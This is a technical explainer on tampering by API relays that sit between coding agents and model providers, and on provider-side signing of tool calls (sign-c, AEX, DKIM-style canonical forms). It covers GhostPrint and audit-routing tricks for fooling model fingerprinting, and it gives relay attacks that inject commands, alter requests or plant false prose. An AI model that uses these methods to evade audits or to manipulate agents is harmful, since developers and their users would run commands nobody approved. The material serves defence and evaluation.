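Tests like these assume that the operator isn't trying to pass them. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) presents GhostPrint, a method for passing them by training a small model to imitate a larger one on the kinds of questions that auditors ask. The training changes only a small set of added weights, which keeps the cost low. The table shows how often each audit accepted the small model as the larger one, before and after this training.

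| Small model posing as a larger one | LLMmap | LLM-idiosyncrasies | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B as 7B | 12% → 95% | 7.2% → 58.5% | 6.7% → 23.3% |
| Qwen2 1.5B as 7B | 4% → 76% | 7.4% → 71.3% | 33.3% → 40.0% |
| Phi-3 mini as medium | 6% → 80% | 28.8% → 64.0% | 43.3% → 60.0% |

LLMmap is the fingerprinting tool used in the shadow-API study, and LLM-idiosyncrasies is a classifier that recognises a model's writing style. LLMmap recognised the genuine model 92% of the time and accepted the disguised Gemma model as genuine slightly more often. The disguise did not make the small model more capable. Gemma scored 38% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the model it imitated scored 59%.

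The paper includes a mathematical argument for why this works. Under its simplified assumptions, no small adjustment can make a weak model match a strong one on every input. But an auditor asks a limited range of questions and uses a simple classifier to compare the answers, so the operator has to match the strong model only on that range and in the features the classifier measures.

Operators can also cheat without training a model. In the same experiments, a small program that recognised audit questions and sent only those to the genuine model evaded detection by LLMmap 35% to 70% of the time.

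Model Equality Testing still rejected the Gemma model disguised with GhostPrint in about three quarters of tests. Attempts to pass off a model from one family as a model from another rarely fooled LLMmap, with success rates of 0% and 6%. The experiments used models of at most 14 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well GhostPrint would work on the much larger models that coding agents use.

### Why a model audit misses one altered command

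A relay can serve exactly the model it advertises and still alter one command in the model's output. An audit that compares the relay's answers with the model's own will correctly find nothing wrong, because the answers it checks are genuine.

Sampling is poorly suited to catching a relay's edits. If a relay alters one response in 10,000, the IRIS formula gives about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one altered response, even if the auditor can recognise every altered response on sight. In practice the chance is lower, because IRIS queries request random strings, which a malicious relay has no reason to alter. If the relay leaves every audit reply unaltered, no number of queries will expose it.

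Statistical tests are more useful against a relay that tampers often. In their strongest attack, Luo and colleagues had the relay ask the same model to rewrite the text around the altered command so that the style would match. They applied Model Equality Testing at the 5% level, and it rejected 54.2% of the disguised runs. It would have rejected about 5% if those runs had been indistinguishable from honest ones. This result weakens their argument that the rewritten response is statistically indistinguishable from an honest one and that nobody can catch such tampering afterwards.

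So the disguise worked a little less than half the time against a general-purpose test not designed for this attack. When the relay tampered with the request instead of the response, the test rejected 90.0% of runs. This kind of detection requires a set of genuine responses for comparison, doesn't identify which command the relay changed, and produces a result only after the agent has acted. It could still expose a relay that attacks many customers over a long period.

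### What limits the harm

The disguise also roughly doubles the tokens used on the affected turn, because rewriting the surrounding text takes an extra call to the model. Luo and colleagues suggest monitoring for this increase. The check works best when the developer supplies their own provider key and can read the provider's usage records. If the relay uses its own account, the developer sees only the numbers the relay reports. An increase alone would not indicate tampering, since some of the relays that Wu and colleagues tested reported thousands of unexplained tokens anyway. Timing is an even weaker signal, because about three quarters of the added delay in Luo and colleagues' tests fell within the normal variation of honest relay traffic.

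A sandbox limits the damage even when nobody detects an altered command, and a credential with few permissions is less useful to a thief. Crosley recommends keeping secrets out of the agent's context where possible and replacing any that have passed through a suspect relay. These measures protect the developer's machine better than they protect the code. The altered Django filter would do no damage inside the sandbox, but it would become dangerous once someone merged the patch and put the website online.

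Human approval can also miss a relay's edits. A developer who approves each command has a good chance of noticing a download from an unfamiliar address in the middle of a bug fix. In one run in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, for example, the relay made the agent download and run an unrelated script while it was fixing a tool that checks database queries. A misspelt package name is easier to overlook, and a plausible line of code is easier still. Approval is most useful against crude attacks, which need no skill to carry out.

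Developers can automate part of this with a hook, a small program that Claude Code runs before each tool call. Crosley points out that a hook can fail without stopping anything. If the hook crashes or times out, Claude Code does not block the call, and a mistyped file path disables the hook without warning. A hook meant to block unlisted commands must therefore explicitly reject any call it cannot interpret, and the developer has to confirm that the hook runs.

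A second, direct connection to a provider gives the agent information that the relay cannot alter. The separate reviewer models used such a connection and stopped some malicious calls, while the agents' built-in reviews stopped none. A mismatch between the relay's response and one the developer requests directly proves little, because models usually choose their words partly at random and two honest responses may propose different commands. Making this comparison also doubles the cost, and it is impossible for people who use a relay because they have no direct access to the provider. To determine whether the relay changed a particular command, the agent needs the provider's evidence of what it sent, such as the signature that Luo and colleagues propose.

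## Signing tool calls at the provider

The simplest way for a provider to supply that evidence is to sign a hash of the exact bytes of the whole response. If a relay changes even one character, the agent's check fails.

Honest relays change characters too. A relay that needs the token counts for billing may parse the JSON and write it out again with the fields in a different order or without the spaces between them. The agent would run the same command either way, but the bytes have changed, so the signature is no longer valid. When Luo and colleagues tried a signature over the raw bytes, verification failed on honest traffic as soon as one field moved. A developer whose agent keeps refusing honest responses will soon turn the check off.

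A workable scheme has to specify which changes to a tool call count as tampering. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, defines tool-call signing by what someone can confirm afterwards: which model issued the call, which tool it named, which arguments it passed, and that nobody tampered with it. The order of the JSON fields doesn't affect any of these.

### How email and web standards handle intermediaries

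Email faced this problem earlier, because some of the mail servers that relay a message rewrap long lines or change the spacing. The usual remedy is DKIM, specified in *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011). The sender's mail server converts a copy of the message into a canonical form, a fixed way of writing it that removes unimportant differences. It signs that copy but sends the message itself unconverted. The receiving server applies the same conversion before checking the signature.

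DKIM offers a "simple" form that tolerates almost no change and a "relaxed" form that tolerates common ones. The relaxed form puts header names in lower case, removes the spaces around the colon and shortens every other run of spaces to one. These two lines therefore have the same relaxed form:

```
SUBJect :  Minutes  of the   meeting
subject:Minutes of the meeting
```

The sender chooses which headers to sign and can list headers that the message lacks. If a server along the way adds one of the missing headers, the signature fails verification.

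DKIM's relaxed form would be unsafe for code. In Python, indentation decides which lines belong to a loop, and the relaxed form reduces indents of four and eight spaces to a single space. A canonical form for tool calls can ignore spaces between JSON fields, but it has to keep every space inside an argument.

Model APIs run over HTTP, which has its own signing standard, *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2024). The signer chooses which parts of a message to cover, and the standard gives rules for writing each part in a fixed form, so the signature survives when an intermediary reorders the headers, adds its own or converts between versions of HTTP. But the signature covers the body only through a header that holds a hash of the body's exact bytes. Tool calls are in the body, so a relay that rewrites the JSON breaks this signature as well.

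Three proposals from 2026 apply these ideas to model responses, with different rules about what may change. In *The AIRP Provenance Seal and Serving Register* (Flores, 2026), the provider signs the exact bytes. In *AEX* (Guan, 2026), the provider signs the whole response in canonical JSON, which fixes the order of fields, the spacing and the format of numbers, so 1 and 1.0 count as the same. Luo and colleagues propose sign-c, which covers only the parts that determine the agent's next action.

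| Change made by the relay | Exact bytes (Flores) | Canonical JSON (Guan) | Tool calls and stop reason (sign-c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorders fields or changes spacing between them | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| Changes the reported token count | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| Rewrites the prose | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| Changes a command | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

Guan also lets a trusted relay sign for the changes it makes. The exact-bytes scheme protects the most, but it works only if every relay leaves the body unchanged. sign-c tolerates the most rewriting but protects the least.

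### How sign-c works

sign-c adds a program at each end of the path. A local verifier, which Luo and colleagues call a shim, runs on the developer's machine between the agent and the relay. A signer runs on the provider's side, in front of the model. Each has its own private key. The agent and the model need no changes, apart from the developer entering the verifier's address where the relay's used to be.

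1. The agent sends its request to the verifier, which signs a hash of the request's canonical form and sends everything to the relay.
2. The relay reads the model name and forwards the request.
3. The signer checks the verifier's signature and passes the request to the model.
4. When the model has answered, the signer extracts the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, name and arguments, and the stop reason. Together these make up the response's canonical form.
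5. The signer signs a short record, b, and attaches the signature to the response.
6. The relay passes the response back.
7. The verifier builds the same record from the response that arrived and the request it remembers sending. It hands the response to the agent only if the signature is valid and the record matches exactly.

The record is

b = ⟨s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c))⟩

where s identifies the session, t is the turn within it, q is the request, and c is the part of the response that the agent acts on. κ converts each into its canonical form, and H is a hash function. If the check fails, the verifier reports whether the cause was a changed tool call, a changed request or a replayed turn.

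Take the earlier response in which the model installs PyYAML. Its canonical form contains this information:

```
tool call 1:  toolu_01 | bash | {"command":"pip install pyyaml"}
stop reason:  tool_use
```

Now suppose an honest relay writes the response out again like this:

```
{"stop_reason":"tool_use","content":[
{"text":"The tests need PyYAML, so I'll install it.","type":"text"},
{"input":{"command":"pip install pyyaml"},"name":"bash",
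"id":"toolu_01","type":"tool_use"}],"model":"claude-opus-5"}
```

Every field has moved, but the verifier extracts the same identifier, tool, command and stop reason. The hash matches and the response passes. If a dishonest relay changes one argument, the verifier extracts something else:

```
tool call 1:  toolu_01 | bash | {"command":"pip install bad-yaml"}
stop reason:  tool_use
```

The hash no longer matches the one in the signed record, and the relay can't sign a new record, so the agent never sees the command.

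The same check catches other edits to the agent's actions. A refusal has an empty list of tool calls, so adding a call changes the canonical form. Swapping two calls changes it too, which matters if one copies a file and the next deletes the original.

The check also depends on the verifier and the agent reading the JSON in the same way. Suppose a relay delivers this argument:

```
{"command": "ls", "command": "rm notes.txt"}
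```

Some JSON parsers keep the first value of a repeated name, and others keep the last. If the model wrote `ls` and a relay added a command to delete a file after it under the same name, a verifier that keeps the first value would approve the response, and an agent that keeps the last would delete the file. Guan's scheme accepts only JSON objects in which every name is unique. A verifier could apply the same rule, or give the agent a copy containing only the values it checked.

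### Why the signature must cover the request

If the provider signed only the tool calls, a relay could still alter the request. Suppose the developer asks the agent to make some failing tests pass, and the relay adds "install bad-yaml first". The model follows what looks like the developer's own instruction, the provider signs the response, and the relay delivers it unchanged. As Flores points out, every check on the response succeeds, and the client receives an authenticated answer to a request it never made. In Luo and colleagues' Django experiment, altering only the request caused the hidden security check to fail in 55.6% of cases, compared with 10.5% without an attack.

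Request binding lets the verifier detect an altered request by comparing the signed request hash with the hash of the request it sent. In sign-c, the signer also checks the verifier's signature on the request, so it can refuse an altered request before the model runs.

To be safe, the provider's signature should cover the contents of the request, not only the client's signature on it. The client's signature depends on the request, but Backman and colleagues explain that with some signature schemes, an attacker can construct a new key under which a signature on a different request has exactly the same value. The provider would then sign a value that the client recognises, even though the provider had answered someone else's request.

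Luo and colleagues define the canonical form of a response by its tool calls and stop reason, then use the same symbol for requests without listing what a request's canonical form includes. Applied literally to a request, that definition would omit the developer's instructions. Request binding protects the question only if the request's canonical form includes the conversation and the descriptions of the available tools.

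Some honest relays add system instructions, tool descriptions or safety text to the request. If the signature covers the whole request, the verifier will reject every response that comes through such a relay. Flores therefore has the client report a mismatch rather than reject the response. That may be reasonable when a person is reading the answer, but an unsupervised agent would already have run the command by the time anyone read the report.

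Guan instead lets the client choose what the hash covers: the whole request, everything except named fields, or only named fields. With the last option, the hash also records which of the named fields were missing, so a relay can't add one undetected. DKIM's rule about absent headers works the same way.

### Stopping a relay from reusing old answers

A genuine response can do harm if it arrives at the wrong time. Suppose the model wrote a command yesterday that correctly restored a database from a backup. Running it again today would erase a day's work. A relay that saved the response could deliver it again with its signature still valid. The request hash would usually reveal the replay, since each request contains the conversation so far. But if the developer opens a new session with the same words as yesterday, the two requests could be identical.

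The verifier uses the session and turn in sign-c's record to reject old responses. If it is waiting for turn 1 of today's session and the signed record names yesterday's, it rejects the response. This works only if session identifiers never repeat. Flores has the client generate at least 128 random bits for each exchange and reject any response that doesn't carry them. The client has to choose the bits because it can't tell whether a number chosen by the provider is new or came from an old response. Backman and colleagues also allow signatures to carry an expiry time, which limits how long a stolen signature is useful.

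A relay could get some control over the command without replaying anything, by submitting the same request several times and delivering the response with the riskiest command. The turn number prevents this only if the signer records which turns it has answered and rejects further requests for them. This rule would also block an honest relay that retries after a network failure, unless the client starts each retry as a new turn.

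### What happens when the relay removes the signature

A relay that cannot forge a signature can still delete it, which is a downgrade attack. The response is still valid JSON, and an agent that checks signatures only when they are present would treat it like one from a provider that doesn't sign.

Crocker and colleagues advise mail systems that use DKIM not to reject a message merely because its signature is missing or invalid, since so much legitimate email would fail the test. Email systems can consider a missing signature alongside other evidence about the sender, and a person usually reads the message before acting on it. An agent that followed the same rule would get no protection from signatures, because any dishonest relay could remove them.

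sign-c uses pinning instead. The verifier stores the provider's public key in advance, together with a policy stating that every response on this route must have a signature. A missing signature then leads to a refusal. Luo and colleagues list what a relay could try against such a route:

| What the relay does | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|
| Removes the signature, or reports that the provider doesn't sign | No signature, although the policy requires one |
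| Signs an altered response itself | A signature that fails under the stored key |
| Sends the request to a different model with no stored key | A signature from the wrong key, or none |
| Forwards nothing | No response |

The relay can still refuse to deliver responses, but the developer will notice that the service has stopped working. Signing also works across a chain of relays, and the developer doesn't need to know how many there are, because none of them has the provider's private key.

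Guan adds a request flag that lets the client require signing, so an honest service that cannot sign returns an error. A dishonest relay could delete the flag, so the client must still enforce the requirement itself.

Pinning puts operators under pressure to switch off signature verification. Backman and colleagues warn that operators may do this to get their systems working again if signatures keep failing. A relay could cause such failures deliberately and tell its customers that the verifier is faulty. Customers with no other way to reach the provider would find it hard to keep the check on. Software can also skip the check by accident. Tests that use only valid signatures will not reveal this, so Backman and colleagues recommend testing with invalid ones too.

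Pinning also limits a relay's ability to switch providers when one fails, which is one reason to use a relay. The verifier will reject the new provider's responses unless the developer has also stored that provider's key.

A switch between two models from the same provider may be harder to catch, because sign-c's record does not cover the model name in the response. The verifier would detect the switch if the provider used a separate key for each model, or if the request hash included the model name. In Flores's scheme, the provider signs the model name directly.

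### Getting the key to the developer

Signing works only if the verifier has the provider's real public key. If the verifier requested the key through the relay, the relay could substitute its own key, then alter every response and sign the result, and the signatures would pass the verifier's check.

Luo and colleagues propose two ways to avoid this. If the developer's machine can reach the provider directly, the verifier downloads the key and the signing policy from a fixed address on the provider's domain. TLS protects this download, which doesn't pass through the relay. A developer could fetch the key this way and still send model traffic through the relay.

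Some developers use a relay because they can't reach the provider. They would get the key and policy in the verifier's installation package, which its publisher signs. Web browsers similarly ship with a list of sites that they will contact only over encrypted connections. The developer then has to trust the source of the package, which must be independent of the relay, because a relay operator that supplied the software could put its own key inside.

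With DKIM, the sender publishes its public key under its own domain in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of domain names, and the receiving server looks it up. Flores proposes that providers declare in a DNS record whether they sign every response, which would let a client detect a missing signature without prior arrangements. Both schemes are only as secure as the DNS lookup, as Crocker and colleagues acknowledge for DKIM. A client whose lookups pass through the relay would have no protection.

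Finding a key at the expected address is not enough reason to trust it, either, because anyone can publish a key on their own domain. Guan points out that a client still needs its own list of acceptable signers or a rule linking each API to one of them.

Keys also have to change from time to time, so that a stolen one doesn't stay useful forever. DKIM lets a domain publish several keys under different labels, so old and new keys can overlap. A key inside an installed program is harder to replace. If the provider switched keys before developers had updated their verifiers, those verifiers would reject genuine responses.

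### What the tests found

Luo and colleagues ran sign-c on new-api, the open-source relay they had used for their attacks. They replayed 353 altered APPS solutions and 58 altered Django patches, and the verifier rejected all of them. On AgentDojo, the success rate of the relay's attacks fell from 74.6% to zero. The agent completed 80.9% of the user's tasks, compared with 87.2% with no attack and no defence. The whole difference came from the banking and Slack tasks.

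It is not very surprising that sign-c rejected every altered response, because each had a different canonical form and nobody can feasibly forge the signature. The test mainly confirmed that the software extracts the right fields. It was less clear whether sign-c would also reject honest responses.

It rejected none of 694 genuine AgentDojo responses, and none of the unaltered originals of the APPS and Django edits. However, false rejections depend on how a particular relay rewrites JSON rather than on chance, and all 694 responses went through the same relay software. Even in a random sample of 694, zero rejections would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%. At that rate, roughly one in five sessions of 50 model calls would contain a false rejection.

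The researchers also varied how much of the response the signature covered, using 439 pairs of original and altered APPS responses. Signatures that left out the tool calls detected none of the tampering. When the signature covered the prose as well as the tool calls, verification failed for every response that the relay had reformatted. Signing just the tool calls and stop reason was the only option that detected all the tampering without false rejections.

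The delay was negligible. With Claude Opus 4.6 on AgentDojo, the median time for the model to respond was 17,796 milliseconds, or about 17.8 seconds. sign-c added 2.97 milliseconds, which is 0.0167% of that:

| Step | Median time |
|---|---|
| Creating the signed record | 1.96 ms |
| Checking it | 0.59 ms |
| Encrypting the request and decrypting the response | 0.42 ms |

Signing and checking the request added about 0.16 milliseconds. The signature algorithm, Ed25519, takes 0.057 milliseconds per signature, so most of the signer's time presumably went into preparing the fields. Even a system a hundred times slower would add less than 2% to the median response time.

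The encryption in the last row is an optional layer that hides the message body from the relay but leaves the model name readable, so the relay can still route requests. This gives developers some confidentiality, but a relay could not convert the encrypted body from one provider's format to another's.

### What a valid signature leaves open

No provider took part in these tests. Luo and colleagues ran the signer themselves, on the same relay software that carried out the attacks. They argue that a signer inside a provider's systems would do the same work. That is plausible with regard to the time per response, but the tests don't show how a provider would protect the private key or manage signing across all its servers. The signature in the experiment proved only that the researchers' signer had handled the response. It would be evidence about the provider only if the provider controlled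 the signer.

The design's most serious weakness is that it leaves the prose unsigned. A relay could rewrite the model's explanation to make a risky command sound routine, or add a line telling the developer to paste something into a terminal. Backman and colleagues' general rule for partly signed messages is to trust only the signed parts. A developer reading an agent's output can't easily follow that rule, because the signed and unsigned parts appear on the same screen.

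Altered prose could also change later commands, because the agent sends the conversation back with each request, including anything the relay has added. Suppose the relay inserts "I have checked bad-yaml and it is the right package" into a response. In the next request, that sentence appears as the model's own earlier statement. If the model relies on it and writes the installation command, the signer will sign a genuine tool call, and the request hash will match because the agent did send that text. This attack is weaker than editing the command directly, since it works only if the model acts on the inserted sentence. The signer could prevent it by recording what the model wrote and comparing that record with the conversation the agent sends back.

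Some agents, such as CaMeL, take their commands from the model's ordinary text. Luo and colleagues say the canonical form would have to include that text for these agents. Relays that build the tool calls themselves are a harder case because the provider has no tool call to sign.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related scheme for messages between an agent and its tools. A call caused by prompt injection still receives a valid signature, so the scheme adds a table of permitted tools and arguments. The table limits the damage but can't stop an attacker who misuses a permitted tool with permitted arguments.

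Under Flores's scheme, a provider that ran a cheaper model than the one it named would have signed the false name. A customer who discovered the deception by other means could then prove that the provider had made the claim.

The false-rejection results cover only reordered fields and changed spacing. Luo and colleagues did not test conversion between providers' formats, which many relays perform. For example, the stop reason for a tool call is "tool_use" in Anthropic's format and "tool_calls" in OpenAI's chat format. The canonical form would have to treat these as equal, and even then a relay that replaced the call's identifier would break the signature. Luo and colleagues also did not test whether the verifier can reassemble responses that arrive in small pieces, as they do for many agents.

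## Signing streamed answers and permitted rewrites

Many agents start receiving a response while the model is still writing it. The provider sends the response as a stream of small JSON messages, or chunks, which the agent joins together. As Anthropic's *Fine-grained tool streaming* explains, a tool call begins with an empty placeholder for the arguments. The arguments follow as fragments of text, which the client joins and parses when another message marks the end of the call. The stop reason arrives later, near the end of the stream.

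If each chunk of such a stream were signed separately, a relay could drop one chunk or swap two, and every remaining signature would still be valid. Numbering the chunks would expose both changes, but a relay could still cut off the end of the answer without leaving a gap in the numbers.

Some relays are also allowed to change what passes through them. A company's gateway might remove phone numbers from answers, add default settings to requests or convert one provider's format into another's. Such changes can break a signature even when the meaning stays the same. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) describes the same problem for signed lists of requirements that AI agents pass to each other.

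Guan designed AEX, short for Attestation EXtension, to handle both streaming and permitted changes.

### Why the signature comes last

A stream signature lets a receiver check each block of a stream in order, without storing the whole stream first. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) uses one to control which actions an agent may take. A person approves a list of instructions in advance and signs the start of the list. Each block contains the hash of the next one, so the software can check every instruction as soon as it arrives.

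A provider can't do this with a model's answer, because the first chunk would have to contain a hash of text that the model has not written yet. The provider has to build the chain in the other direction, combining each new chunk with a hash of everything before it and signing the result at the end. *Repeat-Authenticate Scheme for Multicasting of Blockchain Information in IoT Systems* (2019) describes the same trade-off for broadcasts to small devices. One signature can authenticate all the earlier messages, but the paper recommends this only where the receiver can tolerate a delay.

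Weng and colleagues say that a stream signature should prevent truncation, but their formal definition does not count a stream as forged if it is the beginning of one that the signer produced, and a truncated answer fits that description. To detect truncation, the client must also know where the stream was supposed to end.

### The attestation field and the request hash

To use AEX, a client adds a field named `attestation` to its request. The value can simply be `true`, or it can contain a nonce (a random value that the signer must return), a flag that makes signing compulsory, and a choice of which request fields to protect. The signer adds a field with the same name to the response. In shortened form, the one at the end of a stream looks like this:

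```
"attestation": {
  "kind": "terminal",                // final signature, not a checkpoint
  "iss": "https://api.example.com",  // who signed
  "request_commit": "sha256:...",    // hash of the request
  "output_mode": "stream",
  "output_commit": "sha256:...",     // hash of the whole answer
  "chunk_count": "42",
  "sig": "..."
}
```

The rest of the response keeps its usual format. The client removes this field, calculates both hashes itself and compares them with the signed ones. It then checks that the signature is valid and that the signer is on its trusted list.

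The client chooses one of three ways to calculate the request hash:

| Mode | What the hash covers | What a relay can change undetected |
|---|---|---|
| `full` | The whole request except the attestation field | Nothing |
| `top_level_exclude` | Everything except the fields the client names | Those fields, such as a tracking number |
| `top_level_include` | Only the fields the client names | Every other field |

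In the last mode, if a client sends a question with no tools and protects only the `model` and `messages` fields, a relay could add a `tools` field without changing the request hash. The client can prevent this by also naming `tools`, even though its request has no such field, because the hash records which named fields are absent.

These choices apply only to whole top-level fields. In OpenAI's chat format, the developer's instructions and the conversation share the `messages` field, so a client can't permit a relay to add a system instruction without also leaving the conversation unprotected. The relay would need to sign for that change instead.

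In simplified form, with ‖ meaning "joined to", the request hash is

r = SHA-256(tag ‖ canonical form of (mode, chosen fields, absent fields, nonce))

The tag is a fixed label that differs for requests, responses, chunks and signatures, so nobody can pass off a hash made for one purpose as another. The nonce is optional, but without it, an observer who sees the hash of a short request could guess the request by hashing likely candidates.

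### A three-chunk example

For a stream, AEX first hashes each chunk Cᵢ together with its position i, then adds it to the chain:

Hᵢ = SHA-256(chunk tag ‖ i ‖ canonical form of Cᵢ)

chain₀ = SHA-256(stream tag ‖ r ‖ e)

chainᵢ = SHA-256(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ Hᵢ)

Here e is the hash of the request after any permitted changes, or r if there were none. After n chunks, the signer signs chainₙ and attaches the signature to the last chunk.

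Suppose the model writes the command `rm -r build/tmp`, which deletes a temporary folder inside a project. The provider sends it in three chunks, containing `rm -r ` (with a space at the end), `build` and `/tmp`. To make the arithmetic easy, replace SHA-256 with a toy rule. The three pieces of text have the values 5, 2 and 9, and a chunk's hash is ten times its position plus its value, which gives 15, 22 and 39. To extend the chain, multiply the previous chain value by 7, add the chunk's hash and keep the last two digits. If the request gives a starting value of 40, then:

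chain₁: 7 × 40 + 15 = 295, which leaves 95

chain₂: 7 × 95 + 22 = 687, which leaves 87

chain₃: 7 × 87 + 39 = 648, which leaves 48

The provider signs the value 48. The client repeats the calculation on the chunks it receives:

| What the relay does | Command that arrives | Client's value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | `rm -r build/tmp` | 48 |
| Deletes the second chunk | `rm -r /tmp` | 94 |
| Swaps the second and third chunks | `rm -r /tmpbuild` | 90 |
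| Cuts the stream after the second chunk | `rm -r build` | 87 |

Deleting one chunk would turn a routine clean-up into a command that empties the computer's shared temporary folder, even though the relay adds no text of its own. The client detects the deletion because 94 does not equal 48. When the relay cuts the stream, the client receives no final signature. The relay could save the signature and attach it to the second chunk, but 87 would not match it.

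The starting value ties the answer to the request. If a relay changed the request so that the provider started from 41, the provider would sign 91 while the client calculated 48. A relay could easily find other chunks that lead to 48 with the toy rule, but finding other chunks that lead to the same value with SHA-256 is infeasible.

The chain also changes if an honest relay merges two chunks or splits one, even though the agent would assemble the same command. This should not break sign-c, because it signs the assembled tool calls. AEX requires the relay to sign for either change.

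### Checkpoints in a long answer

A provider can also sign the chain partway through. AEX calls this a checkpoint, and it contains the current chain value and the number of chunks so far. In the example, the provider would sign the chain value 87 and the chunk count 2 at a checkpoint after the second chunk. If the connection then failed, the client could verify that the first two chunks were genuine and detect that the rest was missing.

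However, this checkpoint would authenticate `rm -r build`, which deletes the whole build folder. A checkpoint shows that the model wrote the text so far, but it doesn't show that a command is finished. AEX allows a checkpoint on any chunk before the last, so an agent that acts on checkpoints needs the provider to put one at the end of each tool call.

### Signed receipts for permitted changes

Suppose a company's gateway adds default settings to every request. Under AEX, the gateway signs a receipt containing the hash of the request it received and the hash of the request it sent on. If a second gateway makes another change, the first hash in its receipt matches the last hash in the previous one. The final signature includes all the receipts, and the client checks that they form an unbroken chain from its own request to the one the provider answered.

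Every receipt must use the client's original nonce and choice of protected fields. Otherwise a gateway could exclude the conversation from the hash and then change it freely. The gateway sends its receipts to the signer through a channel the signer trusts, separate from the client's instructions.

AEX records changes to the answer in a similar way. The provider signs a receipt for its original answer, and each gateway signs one that links the answer it received to the answer it passed on. The receipts also record whether each version was a stream or a single object, because AEX hashes the two differently. A gateway that collects a stream and returns one object would record that change.

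The client usually can't see the original answer, so it can't calculate that answer's hash. It can confirm that the provider signed an answer to this request and that trusted gateways signed every later change, but it can't see what they changed. A receipt for removing a phone number looks much like a receipt for replacing a command. The receipt can include a label describing the gateway's policy, but the gateway chooses that label.

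Receipts therefore suit a company that trusts its own gateway and wants a record of its involvement. They would not protect a customer who trusted a reseller from an online marketplace, because the reseller could sign a receipt for its own tampering. For redaction, sign-c is a partial alternative. It leaves prose unsigned, so a gateway could remove a phone number from the explanation without affecting the provider's signature on the tool calls.

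### Why checkpoints and rewritten answers don't mix

Suppose the provider sends two chunks and a checkpoint, and the gateway removes a name from the first chunk. The client can't verify the checkpoint because it covers the original text, which the client never received. The gateway's receipt doesn't help until the model finishes, because it links the complete original answer to the complete rewritten one.

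A client that accepted the checkpoint anyway would treat rewritten text as the provider's own words. Guan therefore forbids the combination, and the client must reject a response that contains both. A future version could add receipts that link part of one stream to part of another, but they would make the protocol and the client's checks considerably more complicated. For now, a client behind a rewriting gateway can't verify any of a streamed answer until the stream ends.

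### What a client can conclude

AEX recommends eight separate outcomes instead of a simple pass or fail:

| Outcome | What the client found |
|---|---|
| `verified_complete` | All the required checks succeeded |
| `verified_prefix` | A valid checkpoint, with the final signature still to come |
| `truncated_after_verified_prefix` | A valid checkpoint, but no usable final signature |
| `truncated_without_terminal` | Chunks, but no valid final signature |
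| `unattested_or_out_of_scope` | No AEX signature that applies |
| `request_mismatch` | A signed request hash that differs from the client's own |
| `key_unavailable` | No usable public key for the signer |
| `tampered` | An invalid signature, a different answer, a broken series of receipts or a forbidden combination |

The distinctions help a client decide what to do next. A truncated stream may only mean that the network failed, so retrying makes sense. A request mismatch may come from a gateway that adds settings without signing for them, which the company can fix. But an agent that requires signatures should refuse to run commands in every case, because a relay may be able to cause some of these errors deliberately, for example by blocking the key's download to trigger `key_unavailable`.

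Even with `verified_complete`, the command may be incomplete. Anthropic warns that a response can reach its length limit partway through a tool call's arguments. The provider would then sign a genuine stream that ends with a partial command. Some software repairs broken JSON by adding the missing quotation mark and bracket, which could make the partial command runnable. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which examined the source code of eleven agent programs, found that the coding agent Pi guards against this. If a message reaches the length limit, Pi refuses to run any of the message's tool calls, because repaired arguments can pass validation even when incomplete.

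### How the prototype performed

Guan built a prototype on a single computer, with a gateway that checked the signatures, two intermediary servers and a simulated provider. The software passed all 60 automated tests: 29 of individual parts, 25 of the whole path and six through a web browser. The tests included altered answers, mismatched requests and truncated streams.

The timing experiment covered five situations, with 20 measured runs of each. All 100 runs ended in `verified_complete`.

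| Situation | Median time to complete | Median time for verification |
|---|---|---|
| Single response | 2.287 ms | 0.495 ms |
| Stream with checkpoints | 243.371 ms | 0.843 ms |
| Request changed by two intermediaries | 2.609 ms | 0.952 ms |
| Rewritten single response | 2.225 ms | 0.710 ms |
| Rewritten stream | 243.028 ms | 1.491 ms |

The streams took longer mainly because the simulator paused twice for 120 milliseconds to make the checkpoints visible. Verification took less than 1.5 milliseconds in every situation, which a developer waiting several seconds for a model would not notice.

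The experiment did not include unsigned responses, so it doesn't measure AEX's total overhead. It also used no real model, no internet connection and no second implementation written by someone else. A second implementation matters because two programs that write the same JSON slightly differently would calculate different hashes, and legitimate responses would fail verification. The results show that the protocol can work and that its cryptography is fast, but not how often it would reject legitimate traffic between real companies.

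### Commands that run before the signature arrives

Some agents run a tool call as soon as the model finishes writing it, while the rest of the response is still streaming. According to *Tool Dispatch*, an unofficial analysis of Claude Code's source code, this is Claude Code's default behaviour and can save seconds per turn. Overstreet's *fire XML tool calls as they arrive during streaming* added the same feature for tool calls written as tagged text in an open-source agent. Calls that arrive through the agent's structured API still wait for the stream to end.

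Other systems start even sooner. *Conveyor* (2024) describes a system that passes pieces of a tool's input to the tool before the model has finished writing the call. In *Executing as You Generate*, Sun, Lin and colleagues (2026) run each Python statement as soon as the model has written it, which shortened error-free runs by up to 37.3%.

A signature at the end of the stream arrives too late for these agents. If the relay has changed the first command, the agent detects the change only after running it.

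How much time an agent loses by waiting depends on what follows the call. A response with one tool call often ends with that call, so the signature would arrive almost immediately. If the model writes 50 tokens per second and another 500 tokens follow the first call, the agent has to wait ten seconds. The agent could wait for the final signature, or the provider could make earlier verification possible:

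| Approach | When a tool call can run | Works with a gateway that rewrites answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the final signature | After the whole response | Yes, with receipts |
| Hold each call until a checkpoint | After that call | No |
| Use an authenticated session | After that call | Only if the session ends at the gateway |

The simplest approach is to wait, as sign-c does. The developer can still read the prose as it arrives. Anthropic's *Stream responses in real-time* says its Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, gives applications complete messages by default. But that setting controls what the application receives, so a developer would still have to check when the tools start running.

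Checkpoints would let the agent run the first call while the model writes the second. The provider would need little extra buffering, since Anthropic's standard streaming already holds back each argument until it is complete and valid. Signing ten checkpoints would add only about 20 milliseconds, based on the 1.96 milliseconds that Luo and colleagues measured for creating a signed record.

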